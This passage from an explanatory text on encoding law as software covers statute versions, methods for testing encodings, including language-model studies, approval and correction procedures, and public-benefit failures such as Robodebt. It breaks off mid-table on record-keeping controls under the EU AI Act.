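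Prior and colleagues included the date in the facts of a case. In one of their German questions, a police officer orders a blood test from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking an available judge. This was unlawful at the time but became lawful in August 2017. On questions of this type, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the right outcome in 35 per cent of cases unaided, 64 per cent with web search and about 80 per cent when software filtered the statutes by date. Web search worked noticeably worse for older cases, so it is a poor substitute for a dated collection of statutes.

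Filtering by date helps only if someone has chosen the right date. A court may decide a case in 2023 about a guarantee given in 2016, five years before a new civil code took effect. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) used Chinese judgments of this kind to test whether nine models could choose the provisions the court had applied and the right version of each. All nine scored above 70 per cent when the new code governed and below 25 per cent when older law did.

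The models did well on separate questions about which statute a provision came from and when new law applies to old events, so they didn't lack legal knowledge. A reminder to consider the timing of events raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the old-law cases from about 14 per cent to about 50 per cent, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached no more than 13 per cent with the same reminder. Newer models may do better. In an encoding, it is safer for the authorised interpreter to decide which event's date counts, and for the program to store that date in its own field. In most cases, a database query can then select the version that applies.

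### Producing the versions

Someone has to keep a database of versions up to date. Amending acts usually contain instructions, such as "in clause 2, replace 300 with 320", and applying them to the earlier text is called consolidation. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on this task with 908 pairs of amendments and German laws. The output was 93 to 99 per cent similar to the correct text, but the one wrong word in a long provision may be the threshold. According to Bae, the models produced exactly the right text in only half of the single steps. Prior and colleagues conclude that people must treat every output as a draft and check it.

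French attempts to consolidate legislation automatically have had mixed results. Etcheverry (2025), in *Algorithm for Automatic Legislative Text Consolidation*, reports a success rate of just over 63 per cent on a difficult bill, after a few hours of processing. *Towards an Automatic Consolidation of French Law* (2023) reports that an older tool, Legistix, automated 93 per cent of the operations previously done by hand, and that some of the remaining instructions were ambiguous even to a human reader.

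The same paper suggests avoiding the problem by writing each amendment as a short program as well as in prose. Its sample program fetches a clause of the commercial code by its identifier and date, creates a version for the following day and specifies which words to replace. Parliament could vote on the program along with the amending text. The program would produce an exact new version on the right date, but the drafters would still have to state which earlier cases stay under the old one.

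## Testing whether the encoding says what the law says

An encoder who has the right version of a clause can still misread it or make a mistake in the code. Organisations test for these errors and then call the encoding "validated", a word that can mean three different things.

### Three meanings of "validated"

1. The code runs. It returns a result for every set of facts it accepts, without crashing.
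2. The results match the requirement, which is the reading that the authorised interpreter chose.
3. That reading is right in law.

The heating grant program could meet the first two conditions and fail the third. Suppose again that the national act behind the grant counts income after tax, while the council's interpreter chose income before tax, and that a resident averages 280 after tax but 310 before. The program runs normally and refuses him, in line with the requirement, although he is entitled to the grant under the act. It also passes all the council's test cases, because someone worked out the expected results by hand from the same requirement. Adding more test cases based on that requirement would not reveal the error.

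### Who supplies the right answers

A test needs a set of facts and a correct result to compare with the program's output. Suppose an encoder takes "weekly income" to mean the latest week's income. The encoder writes a program that refuses the woman who earned 280, 280, 280 and 340, then writes a test that expects a refusal, so the test passes. Tests like this can catch a typing error but not a misreading of the rule, because the expected result comes from the same reading as the program.

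To test a person's reading of the law, the council needs an independent answer key, meaning correct or official outcomes recorded by someone else. The table lists sources of answers from least to most independent.

| Source of the answers | What a mismatch can reveal | Why the answers may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder | Slips in the code | They repeat the encoder's reading |
| A second lawyer | Misreadings by the encoder | Both may rely on the same mistaken guidance |
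| An official calculator | Departures from the agency's reading | The agency may misread the law, or its software may have bugs |
| Past decisions | Departures from what officials do | The practice may be unlawful |
| Court rulings | Readings that courts reject | A higher court may disagree |

A second lawyer is independent only if they work from the source text and the facts, without seeing the code or the encoder's notes. This is expensive. Staff at a large French administration told Merigoux and colleagues in interviews that tight budgets limited the number and quality of the test cases its lawyers wrote.

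Past decisions are plentiful, and the officials who made them didn't know how the encoder would read the law. But officials can apply a rule wrongly for years. If New Zealand's benefits office did wrongly turn people away until their redundancy money ran out, an encoding that repeated the mistake would match the office's files, and a correct one would look faulty. The files would also omit anyone who believed the office's advice and never applied. A mismatch with past decisions is therefore a reason to ask a lawyer, who may conclude that the encoding is right.

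Court rulings have the most authority, but they are few, mostly concern disputed points, and can be overturned. Bae mentions a 2008 ruling in which South Korea's Supreme Court held that an old addendum to a tax act still applied after the act was completely revised. In 2012, the Constitutional Court held that this reading was unconstitutional.

### Boundary cases

In a boundary test, the tester tries values just below, exactly at and just above each threshold. For the heating grant, these would be average incomes of 299.99, 300 and 300.01, and applications on the day before, the day of and the day after a 66th birthday. The income tests would fail if a programmer had typed "300 or less" instead of "below 300", or had rounded the average before comparing it.

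The tester should take the thresholds from the source text, because if the encoder left out a condition, the code has no threshold for it and a tester who works from the code will miss it too. Boundary tests can't show that the encoder averaged the wrong kind of income, because the program processes 299.99 the same way whether it is income before or after tax.

### Relations between cases

Sometimes a tester knows how two results should be related without knowing what either should be. Software engineers call tests based on such relations metamorphic. For example, if the grant depends on average income over four weeks, reordering the weeks shouldn't change the result. A program that uses only the latest week's income fails this test because it refuses someone with weekly incomes of 280, 280, 280 and 340 but pays someone with 340, 280, 280 and 280.

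This method would also have caught the copied residence record in the section 121 program for house sales. A couple's tax shouldn't depend on whose name they enter first. If only one spouse lived in the house and that spouse is entered first, the program taxes none of a 300,000 gain. If the other spouse is entered first, the program has no record of anyone living there and presumably taxes all of it. The tester can see that something is wrong without working out the right amount. The method would probably miss the program's other error, in the cap for joint returns, because once someone had corrected the residence record, the program would tax none of the gain in either order.

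The relation itself has to be legally correct. The order of the weeks is irrelevant only if the grant depends on average income, so someone who reads "weekly income" as the latest week's income would reject that test. A relation saying that a benefit never rises with income would be wrong for the US earned income tax credit, which at first rises with earnings. Bae describes Synedrion, a system that uses relations suggested by a language model to repair US tax software, and notes that it doesn't check whether a relation reflects only one reading of the law.

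### Comparing two implementations

If another program already applies the same rules, a tester can give both programs the same cases and investigate every difference. Merigoux and colleagues did this with French family benefits, which depend on 27 articles of the social security code and several executive orders. They encoded the rules in about 1,500 lines of Catala, including the legal text, and compared the results with the state's online simulator. They found no differences, but couldn't compare cases in which social services had custody of a child because the simulator didn't cover them.

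They then read the simulator's published source code and found a mistake. In the overseas territories, the income cap doesn't apply to families with one child, but the simulator applied it anyway, while the new encoding correctly did not. Their tests, which used the simulator's results as the answer key, had missed this, presumably because no test case involved a one-child family overseas with an income above the cap. The official code was corrected after they reported the mistake.

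The comparison for Mlang had a different purpose, which was to learn how M, the French tax administration's own language for writing tax rules, behaves. *A Modern Compiler for the French Tax Code* (Merigoux, Monat and Protzenko, 2020) describes how the team built Mlang to replace the administration's ageing compiler, the software that turns those rules into a program a computer can run. At first the team could learn how M behaved only by inventing tax returns and typing them into the public online simulator. Later, officials let them read the old compiler's source code on the premises. The work took more than a year, partly because M handles some values in unusual ways. A box left blank on a tax return counts as undefined, and a condition that depends on an undefined value is usually undefined too, so programmers add zero to turn blanks into numbers. M also rounds by adding 0.50005 where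 most software would add 0.5, so 10.49996 becomes 11.

Mlang reproduces these behaviors. It matches all of the administration's private tests, which is strong evidence that it can replace the old compiler, but the tests can't show whether the administration interprets the tax code correctly.

### Generating inputs for every branch

People who invent test cases by hand tend to overlook unusual combinations. CUTECat, which Goutagny, Fromherz and Monat (2024), in *CUTECat*, developed for Catala programs, searches for them automatically:

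1. It runs the program on some starting facts and records each condition the program checks along the way.
2. It reverses the last condition and asks a solver, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of conditions, for new facts that fit.
3. It runs the program on the new facts and repeats the process until it has tried every path it can find.

Goutagny and colleagues use an invented income tax as an example. The rate is 20 per cent, falling to 10 per cent for low incomes and 15 per cent for families with three or more children. CUTECat covers the program with four tests.

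| Income | Children | Program's result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Tax of 0 |
| 0 | 3 | Conflict between the two lower rates |
| 10,000.01 | 2 | Tax of 2,000 |
| 10,000.01 | 3 | Tax of 1,500 |

The second test is the most useful because it shows that the invented law doesn't specify which rate a large family on a low income should pay. But all four tests miss an error at the income threshold, the same mistake as in the Catala tutorial. A childless person who earns exactly 10,000 should pay 2,000, but the program charges 1,000. CUTECat's tests cover every branch, but none uses that income, the only one at which the text and the code differ. CUTECat also has a setting that makes it favor round amounts such as 11,000, which are easier for lawyers to check by hand but are even further from the threshold.

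CUTECat generated 186,390 tests of the Catala encoding of French housing benefits for tenants in 6 hours and 37 minutes. The tests revealed one conflict between rules, which affects people who rent a single bedroom and share it with roommates. Merigoux had already found it by hand and asked the authorities, who thought the case unlikely and never said which rule should prevail. Some of the other tests described households that probably can't exist, such as overseas families in a housing zone that seems to be used only in mainland France.

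Goutagny and colleagues also planted errors in 20 copies of a restricted version of the housing program, and CUTECat found all of them, in about half a second on average. But every planted error made the program stop, either with a conflict or because no rule applied. A wrong percentage would produce a believable amount, and CUTECat cannot detect that kind of error. A lawyer would have to work out the expected results, which is impossible for all 186,390 cases, though a lawyer could check a sample. The tool also handles dates and lists only partially, so it may miss paths that depend on them, which is a serious gap because legislation is full of dates.

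### Searching for cases where two encodings disagree

A solver can also compare two encodings of the same rule. Suppose one encoding of a heating grant rule averages four weeks of income and another uses only the latest week. The solver searches for facts on which only one encoding awards the grant, and might return weekly incomes of 280, 280, 280 and 340. Nobody has to write the expected result in advance, and a lawyer needs to review only cases where the encodings disagree. If the solver proves that no such cases exist, the encodings are equivalent.

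In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) applied this method to ten provisions of EU law. Nine language models each encoded every provision as a tree of true-or-false conditions. Because the models divided the provisions differently, Claude Opus 4.6 first matched the conditions that meant the same thing. A solver then found combinations of true and false conditions for which two encodings gave different results, and Claude turned a selection of these into short scenarios for a lawyer to judge.

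Vernie and Grabmair focused on the 304 pairs of encodings that shared enough conditions to compare usefully. About half were equivalent. How much structure two encodings shared was almost unrelated to the number of cases on which they disagreed, so a reviewer can't assume that two encodings with similar structure will give the same results.

One of the stories concerns Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which bans some systems that infer people's race from biometric data. A company sells police forces a system that infers race from facial geometry, and doesn't use it to label or filter lawfully acquired data. Four encodings prohibit the system and four allow it. They differ on whether the exception for law enforcement stands alone or covers only lawfully acquired data, as do legal commentators. Vernie and Grabmair don't say which reading is right, and the solver can't settle it, but a ministry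 would still be better off learning about this disagreement before adopting an encoding.

Another story turned out to involve an ordinary encoding mistake. EU consumer law can treat a contract term as unfair if the parties didn't negotiate it individually. In the story, a gym manager improvises a clause limiting the gym's liability for injuries to 500 euros and can't prove that the customer negotiated it. The encoding by the model Kimi K2.5 treats a term as non-negotiated only if the business both drafted it in advance and can't prove negotiation, so it classifies the clause as fair. Claude's and GLM-5.1's encodings require only one of these conditions and classify the clause as unfair, which Vernie and Grabmair consider correct.

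But GLM-5.1 and Kimi also shared an error, which comparing their two encodings can't expose. Both treated drafting in advance as part of the definition of a non-negotiated term, although the directive gives it only as one situation in which a term counts as non-negotiated. Adding more models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models given the same text and trained on similar material may well make the same ones. The models also had only the article, without related articles, official guidelines or case law. The method also depends on Claude having matched the conditions correctly, which Vernie and Grabmair could not verify.

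### Translating the code back into prose

Most lawyers can't read code, so it seems natural to translate an encoding back into ordinary language and check whether the meaning is the same. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) automated this check for 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. A language model encodes a rule, translates the encoding back into prose, then encodes that prose without seeing the original. A solver checks whether the two encodings are logically equivalent. If they aren't, a model decides which of the three translations went wrong and tries to repair it, up to three times.

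Before repairs, between 45 and 67 per cent of the rules passed, depending on the model and the area of law. After repairs, 79 to 86 per cent passed when one model did all the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 diagnosed the errors in GPT-5.2's translations, 91 per cent passed for traffic and 95 per cent for wildlife.

These increases don't necessarily mean that the original encodings improved. If the model attributes a failure to the prose or the second encoding, the repair doesn't change the original. For the traffic rules, Claude attributed the failure to the second encoding in 55 per cent of its diagnoses and to the original in only 25 per cent. Many rules may therefore have passed with their original encodings unchanged.

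Amrollahi and colleagues also used a separate language model to compare the original rules with the translated prose. Across their repair experiments, the model classified the two as unrelated or contradictory for 16 per cent of the rules that passed and 29 per cent of those that failed. One of the researchers also checked 25 encodings without knowing the solver's results, and judged as faithful 13 of the 14 that had passed and 8 of the 11 that had failed. The other four had minor errors. Passing therefore gives some reassurance that an encoding is faithful, but most of the failures in this sample were false alarms.

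An outside test was less encouraging. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tried round-trip translation on 488 encodings of general logic problems, 184 of them wrong in ways that simply running the solver didn't reveal. Round-trip translation scored a correct encoding above an incorrect one 57.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The problems weren't legal texts, so the result may not carry over to statutes. Singh and colleagues were also promoting their own checking method, which scored 95.0%.

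The method has a more basic weakness, which the heating grant can illustrate. Suppose the encoder forgets the care-home exclusion:

| Stage | Conditions for the grant |
|---|---|
| Source text | Resident, 66 or over, income below 300, not living in residential care |
| First encoding | Resident, 66 or over, income below 300 |
| Prose made from the code | Resident, 66 or over, income below 300 |
| Second encoding | Resident, 66 or over, income below 300 |

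The two encodings are identical, so the solver reports that they are equivalent, and the council then pays people in care homes. The first translation omits the exclusion, and every later stage repeats the omission. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that their check can't detect a condition missing from both encodings. Their comparison of the original rule with the translated prose might detect it, but that comparison relies on a general-purpose model that can err when two texts share many words. A lawyer who read the source text and the translated prose side by side would have a good chance of spotting the missing exclusion, and such a review is probably the best use of the translation.

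### What a proof covers

Mathematical proof can rule out some errors entirely, but "proven" is as easy to misunderstand as "validated". Merigoux and colleagues used F*, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that a central step in Catala's compiler preserves the meaning of the code. This step turns expressions for base rules and exceptions into more ordinary programming constructs. The proof took about a month and 3,500 lines. It was worth the effort because the team discovered that the usual form of the theorem was false for their compiler, and they had to prove a different one.

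The proof leaves out some features of the Catala language, and the working compiler is separate code, which the team compared with the proven version by eye. The proof also doesn't cover the later step that produces Python code, where Goutagny and colleagues found that numbers were sometimes rounded differently than in Catala's own interpreter. A more complete proof could have ruled out this fault in the translation software.

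Even a complete proof would guarantee only that the compiled program does what the Catala code specifies. The section 121 program would still copy the wrong spouse's residence record. Singh and colleagues make the same point about solvers, which can prove what follows from an encoding but not that the encoding represents the original text. To prove that a legal reading is right, someone would first have to write the law's meaning in a formal language. That would be another encoding, which a lawyer would have to check against the law.

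## Approval, responsibility and correction

Testing shows the council how the heating grant program behaves, but someone still has to decide whether to use it. Approval means that a person or body with the authority accepts an encoding for a stated use and takes responsibility for the decisions it produces. A program that passes every test still needs approval. An approver can also knowingly accept a program that fails a test, such as one that can't handle a missing week of income, and send the affected applicants to a caseworker.

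Approval determines who has to answer when a resident asks why the program refused her. It doesn't correct a misreading of the law or policy, and how far anyone can rely on an approved encoding depends on its legal status.

### Who does what

| Role | Task | In the heating grant |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreter | Settles what the text means | Chooses the four-week average |
| Encoder | Writes the requirement in a formal language | Writes the four lines of code |
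| Tester | Looks for cases the encoding gets wrong | Works out expected results from the policy |
| Approver | Accepts or rejects the encoding for a stated use | Allows automatic payments and refusals |
| Operator | Runs the encoding and reports faults | Maintains the payment software |

Few councils can spare five people for one grant. The interpreter can also be the approver, since both roles require authority over the policy, and the encoder can also run the software. The encoder shouldn't be the only tester, because the tests would repeat any misreading in the code. The encoder also shouldn't approve the work, since a programmer under deadline pressure has a reason to overlook a doubt. A council with one lawyer and one programmer could therefore ask an experienced caseworker to do the testing.

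Approvers often can't read code. Interoperable Europe's *Rules as Code* (2025), a document on an EU website for public administrations, proposes that the officials responsible for a policy set the basic requirements for compliance tests and accept or reject the results. Others write the tests, but the officials remain accountable for every decision about compliance. This seems workable if they receive the results as cases they can judge, such as "aged 70, average income 299.60, refused".

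The operator shouldn't be the approver either, because it may prefer whichever rule is easiest to run. This can happen without anyone planning it, as with French housing benefits, which cost about 18 billion euros a year and go to more than 5.5 million recipients. The national family benefits fund calculates most of these benefits. *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022) reports that the ministries supervising the fund can't see its source code and lack the expertise to inspect it. If the fund says it can't implement a regulation, officials rewrite the regulation. The fund also chooses the improvement targets that the ministries set for it.

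The application form asks families for a child's date of conception, which is medical information, probably because this makes the calculation easier to program. The account of the ministries is based on four interviews with ten officials, and the fund's IT managers gave few replies, so the fund might describe the relationship differently.

### What the approval record contains

The approval record has to let a stranger reconstruct the decision years later. Suppose the council has raised the income limit from 300 to 320 and approves version 1.4 of its encoding. The record might read as follows:

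| Entry | Version 1.4 |
|---|---|
| Source | Heating grant policy, clause 2, as amended on 10 January |
| Reading | Four-week average before tax; the new limit covers applications made from 1 April |
| Approved uses | Automatic payment and refusal; website calculator |
| Evidence | Test results, the tester's name and the source of the expected answers |
| Known gaps | Cases with missing weeks go to a caseworker |
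| Disagreement | A welfare adviser thinks the national act counts income after tax |
| Approver and authority | Head of benefits, under powers delegated by the council |
| Dates | Approved 20 March, in use from 1 April, review due in a year |

Recording the disagreement means the council will know where to look first if the adviser turns out to be right, though officials may be tempted to leave it out because it could embarrass the council in court. The approved uses also need to be recorded, because a program that is good enough for a website calculator may not be good enough for decisions to refuse people money. Without this entry, a technician could reasonably assume that approval for one use covers the other.

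### One amendment, an emergency and a withdrawal

When this amendment came up earlier, the new limit reached the payment software two weeks late and a resident lost her grant. With an approval process, the work starts when the council votes on 10 January:

1. The interpreter decides which applications the new limit covers. The council's resolution gives only a starting date, so she chooses the date of application over the date of decision and records why.
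2. The encoder adds the limit of 320 for applications from 1 April and keeps 300 for earlier ones.
3. The tester works from the resolution and tries incomes of 319.99, 320 and 320.01 on 31 March and 1 April. He also tries someone with an average of 310 who applied on 28 March and whose case is decided on 20 April. The expected result is a refusal.
4. The approver reads the results and signs on 20 March.
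5. The operator installs version 1.4 in the payment software and the website calculator, and confirms on 1 April that both are using it.

On 2 June a court rules that the national act counts income after tax, as the adviser had thought. The council's database holds only income before tax, so correcting the program will take weeks. Tax only reduces income, so anyone the program pays would also qualify under the court's reading, and only the refusals for excess income are in doubt. That afternoon the approver changes the control without changing the encoding. She orders the operator to keep paying automatically and to send all those refusals to a caseworker.

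An urgent approval like this needs a named deputy in case the approver is away, and a record of any tests the council skipped. It should also expire, perhaps after 30 days, because otherwise nobody has much reason to replace it. When it expires, caseworkers take over until someone approves a proper replacement.

By July the encoder has written version 1.5, which uses income after tax. The approver accepts it and withdraws version 1.4. If version 1.5 crashed on its first morning, a technician would normally restore the previous version, but that would bring back refusals based on a reading the court has rejected. A withdrawal therefore has to specify what runs in place of the old version, which here is the June arrangement. The council has to notify any outsiders who copied the encoding, such as a charity with its own calculator. It must also keep a copy of version 1.4 to explain the refusals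 made in April and May.

### Procedures in France, the Netherlands and Jersey

In France, according to Merigoux and colleagues, lawyers usually write a detailed specification in ordinary language, and programmers turn it into code, often without looking at the statute. Any misreading in the specification ends up in the software. The Catala team has a lawyer and a programmer work side by side on one document that contains both the legal text and the code. The lawyer doesn't write code, but can object as soon as the programmer makes an assumption.

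The team used this method to encode French housing benefits, starting from 106 pages of legislation and regulations. The work exposed mistakes in the law. One official order gave an amount as 459 euros when it should have been 59.47, and a whole table of figures was missing. The team reported both mistakes, and a new order corrected them on 29 July 2022. But the authorities never told the team which of two conflicting rules applies to tenants who share a bedroom. A lawyer and a programmer can find such a question but have no authority to answer it, and nobody in government had a duty to reply.

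The Dutch method Wetsanalyse ("law analysis") deals with that problem more directly. Ausems, Bulles and Lokin described it in a 2021 book of the same name, based on work at the Dutch tax administration. A team of lawyers and information analysts first decides which provisions to cover. It marks each phrase by its legal function, such as a person with a right or duty, a condition, a calculation or a time limit. The team then defines the terms and checks its analysis against example cases. If the legislation does not settle something the system needs, the team reports a gap in policy for the responsible officials to fill. The team builds the model that programmers work from only after these steps. In the heating grant, the team would report "weekly income" as a gap before anyone wrote code, and the council would make the choice.

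Jersey's Legislative Drafting Office can go further because it writes the law. When a drafter restates a provision as if-then conditions and finds a gap, she can ask the policy officer what the minister wants and change the wording before the island's assembly votes. The policy officer can also test cases on the map of conditions. After enactment, closing the same gap generally takes a court ruling or an amending law, although Jersey has broader powers than many countries to correct errors without one. The office would therefore encode new laws as it drafts them and leave most existing laws alone.

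The office is also testing a tool that links each use of a defined term to its definition. Drafters add the links by hand, since software would link words that only look like the defined term. In older laws, only a court can decide whether an ambiguous word has its defined meaning. The office reports that adding the links keeps drafters alert and helps reviewers spot errors, though it is assessing its own tool.

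Jersey's office would let a government department publish the rules behind its IT system, provided that the computer doesn't decide any question the law reserves for a person. The office is wary of any project that aims to automate public decisions without such limits.

These procedures focus on interpreting the law or policy correctly, but they don't cover approval of the software that pays or refuses people.

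### San Francisco's reporting requirements

San Francisco is a rare documented case of a language model doing the searching while officials made the decisions. The city's codes and resolutions run to about 16 million words, and hundreds of provisions require departments to write reports. *Code Rot* (Ho, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stanford researchers and the City Attorney's Office set out to find these provisions and remove the useless ones. Although the aim was to repeal provisions rather than encode them, the project raised the same question of who decides.

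The researchers built STARA, which uses a language model to classify every provision in a legal code. They first tried it on the city's commissions, which nobody had managed to count. STARA found all 113 on the city attorneys' list and more than 30 others. This is encouraging, but nobody knows how many commissions both the list and STARA missed.

The search returned 528 reporting requirements. An ordinary ordinance couldn't change about 40 of them, mostly because they were in the city's charter or tied to a ballot measure. City attorneys then contacted the department responsible for each of the other 488. Some departments discovered duties they hadn't known about. Others defended reports that looked obsolete but still helped with oversight. The attorneys judged whether an ordinance could change each requirement, and the departments decided whether to propose changing it.

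The elected Board of Supervisors held hearings and had some reports reinstated. It passed the ordinance by seven to four on 14 July 2026, and the final version deletes or consolidates 174 of the 528 requirements, about a third. Ho and colleagues say the other 354 survived because policymakers thought them worth keeping, but that can't be true of the roughly 40 that the ordinance could not amend. It is also hard to tell how much the supervisors changed. The original proposal covered about 35 per cent of the 488 amendable requirements, or roughly 171, which is slightly fewer than the final 174 despite the reinstatements.

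Departments had an interest in writing fewer reports, so the supervisors were a necessary check. Several complained that the 362-page package was too large, and one admitted using AI to make sense of it before voting. Ho and colleagues reply that officials had vetted every provision separately and that cleaning up one provision at a time doesn't work. A 2023 ordinance meant to reduce reporting had removed two requirements and added one. They also cite the city's planning department, which suspected that hardly anyone read many of its reports. One report overstated evictions by about 40 per cent, and nobody noticed. That supports cutting reports, but it doesn't show that a supervisor can review hundreds of changes at once.

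Ho and colleagues helped run the San Francisco project, so they aren't neutral judges of it, but their comparison with a federal project is useful. A tool built to review contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs valued more than a thousand of them at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Its output led to the cancellation of at least two dozen contracts. In San Francisco, an attorney and the department concerned would have had a chance to catch such an error before anyone acted on it.

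### Where the safeguards were missing

In September 2004, Colorado began using a new computer system to decide who qualified for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and other benefits. Legal scholar Danielle Citron examined it in her 2008 article "Technological Due Process". By April 2007, programmers had put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system. One denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits found in neither federal nor state law. Another cut off food stamps for people with past drug problems, contrary to Colorado law. The system produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions.

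Programmers made errors when encoding Colorado's rules, and those errors amounted to new policy that nobody had authority to make. Citron objects that the state would have had to give public notice and invite comments before changing these rules openly, while programmers changed them without any procedure. The missing safeguard was an approver who compared each encoded rule with its source before it went live. That check would have shown that no clause supported the income limit for cancer patients.

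Australia's Robodebt scheme had a different fault, which was to assume that people earned the same amount every fortnight. From 2015 the government looked for overpaid benefits by spreading people's annual income from tax records evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned 1,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Her annual income of 13,000 dollars averages 500 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned 500 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported nothing, and would claim a debt unless she could prove otherwise, often with payslips several years old.

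The software did the averaging correctly, but the law based benefits on what people actually earned in each fortnight. This reading of the law was unauthorised, and some officials knew it. The Royal Commission found in July 2023 that the proposal put to cabinet didn't disclose government lawyers' 2014 advice that the plan didn't fit the legislation. More testing of the code wouldn't have helped. The scheme needed an approver who couldn't sign without seeing the legal advice, which is a practical reason for recording disagreement.

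The government was also far too slow to correct the error. In March 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, ruled that averaging alone couldn't prove a debt. The department didn't appeal, but it kept relying on averaging, and the government conceded the point in court only in November 2019. The Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed about 1.76 billion Australian dollars from some 433,000 people and collected about 751 million of it from 381,000 of them.

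Tennessee's Medicaid programme decided who could keep their coverage using a system that cost more than 400 million dollars. In August 2024, a federal judge ruled in *A.M.C. v. Smith* that the state had broken Medicaid law and violated enrollees' constitutional right to due process. The system sometimes reached the wrong decision because it had failed to load the right data or had assigned people to the wrong household. The fault here lay mainly in the encoding and the data handling around it, since nobody defended the wrong household assignments as a reading of the law.

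The state's notices and appeals process, which should have caught these errors, also had serious defects. The judge wrote that people entitled to coverage shouldn't need luck, perseverance and zealous lawyering to get it. The lawsuit covered people removed from the programme since March 2019, and the ruling came more than four years after it was filed. News reports said that thousands of people were wrongly denied benefits, but gave no exact count.

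### Challenging an encoded rule

Someone who receives a refusal letter can usually dispute the facts, but needs more information to dispute the rule. Suppose the council refuses a resident because his income before tax averages 340, though his income after tax is 300. A letter that says only "your income is too high" doesn't tell him what rule to dispute. He needs to know which clause the council applied, which figures it used, that it counted income before tax, and that a program made the decision. He can then take the letter to an adviser, who may know that the national act differs. Publishing the source code would help the adviser more than the resident, who needs the council's interpretation of the clause in plain words.

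Citron argued that automated systems should keep an audit trail of the rules behind each decision, and that officials hearing appeals should explain how far they relied on the computer. The second proposal matters because an official who only reruns the program will get the same answer. A person who appeals needs an official who can depart from the encoded rules and a tribunal that can reject the interpretation of the law behind them. In a case like Robodebt, the authority should also stop collecting the money during the dispute, and the person shouldn't have to disprove a debt that the authority hasn't established.

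If he wins, the council could pay him and continue to refuse everyone else in his position. That is roughly what happened after Carney's ruling. A successful challenge to an encoded rule should instead start a search for every decision that relied on the same reading:

1. The interpreter revises the requirement to fit the ruling.
2. The operator lists every decision made under a version that used the old reading, including versions before the current one.
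3. The council reruns those cases with the corrected encoding and the original facts.
4. It pays people who were wrongly refused without making them apply again.
5. Where it lacks a fact, such as income after tax, it asks for it.

The list won't include people who saw "not eligible" on the website calculator and never applied. The council can reach them only with publicity and an extended deadline. Other rulings show that people received too much. The council should then correct future payments, but it has a weak case for reclaiming money that people spent in reliance on its mistake.

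Many legal systems treat a decision as final once the time for appeal has passed, which may stop an authority from correcting it. In Britain, section 27 of the Social Security Act 1998 generally prevents other claimants from using a new ruling to claim benefits for periods before it. Governments can reasonably defend such limits because reopening thousands of paper files is expensive and budgets have to close at some point. That defence is weaker when a program made the decisions, because the authority can find the affected cases with a query and rerun them in bulk. Australia's government announced refunds for about 470,000 Robodebt debts in May 2020, more than three years after Carney's ruling.

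### The cost of doing this properly

Critics can fairly object that all this is slow and expensive, and that delay also does harm. While the council waits for a signature, a resident with an income of 310 may go without heating. San Francisco's officials took about two months to turn the idea into a draft ordinance, and the board took another 13 months to pass it.

The available evidence mostly concerns how long encoding takes. In *An Experimental Analysis of the Legal Coding Process* (Cristani, Governatori and colleagues, 2025), 14 people each encoded seven Italian legal texts in defeasible deontic logic. They averaged about four seconds per character, or two hours for a page of 1,800 characters. A page would take 54 minutes at the fastest rate measured and just under three hours at the slowest (the paper gives 3 hours 57 minutes for the slowest, which doesn't match its own rate).

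From this, Cristani and colleagues estimate the work needed to encode Italy's Criminal Code, which has 832 articles:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Encoding the articles | 485 |
| Finding example cases | 485 |
| Encoding the example cases | 1,455 |
| Testing | 388 |
| Total | 2,813 |

On these figures, example cases and testing take more than four-fifths of the effort, so a budget that covers only the encoding will be far too small. Even the full estimate is probably too low. The researchers recruited 30 people and kept the 14 who completed a trial accurately, so the average error rate of 6 per cent describes a selected group. The estimate also leaves out approval and the time the interpreter needs to resolve discrepancies between coders, which the researchers expect to be long but can't predict.

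The French housing benefits project is a useful comparison because its rules are real and notoriously complicated. Merigoux and colleagues report 50 hours of paired work and 120 hours of legal research and other programming, and put the total at one and a half to two person-months. That is roughly two to three hours per page of law, close to the Italian figure, and very little work for benefits worth 18 billion euros a year. But the state doesn't use the encoding to make payments, and keeping one up to date through every amendment would take more work.

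Ongoing funding may be harder to find than initial funding. Jersey's project had dedicated funding from 2023 until mid-2025 and now continues as part of the drafting office's ordinary work, with help from volunteers. A council could face the same problem once its first encoding is live and the budget for new software has run out.

The approval procedure should match the change. Replacing 300 with 320 needs a decision about dates, a few boundary tests and a signature, which two or three people could manage in a day. A new way of proving debts against hundreds of thousands of people needs independent legal advice and a trial on real cases, however long they take. If small changes get a faster track, officials may describe a new policy as a technical update to use it. The interpreter should therefore decide which track a change takes, because the people waiting for the software have the strongest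 reason to choose the faster one.

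## How an approved requirement becomes a working control

An approved requirement specifies what must be true, but not how to check it. To build a control, someone must decide what to measure, where and how often to measure it, and what happens after a failure. Even a short legal duty to keep records leaves all four undecided.

### Two controls for one duty

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep the logs that those systems generate automatically. According to *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), providers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. For the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, the duty applies from 2 December 2027.

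Suppose a company runs software that ranks job applicants. Its lawyer, as the authorised interpreter, decides that six months is long enough to keep this software's logs and counts it as 184 days, the longest that six calendar months in a row can last. The requirement is to keep every log entry for at least 184 days. The company could then build a preventive control, which stops a breach before it happens, and a detective control, which finds one afterwards.

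| | Preventive control | Detective control |
|---|---|---|
| What it measures | Age of any entry that someone tries to delete | Entries written on each of the last 184 days, against entries still stored |
| Where | In the storage service | In a separate checking program |
| How often | At every deletion request | Every night |
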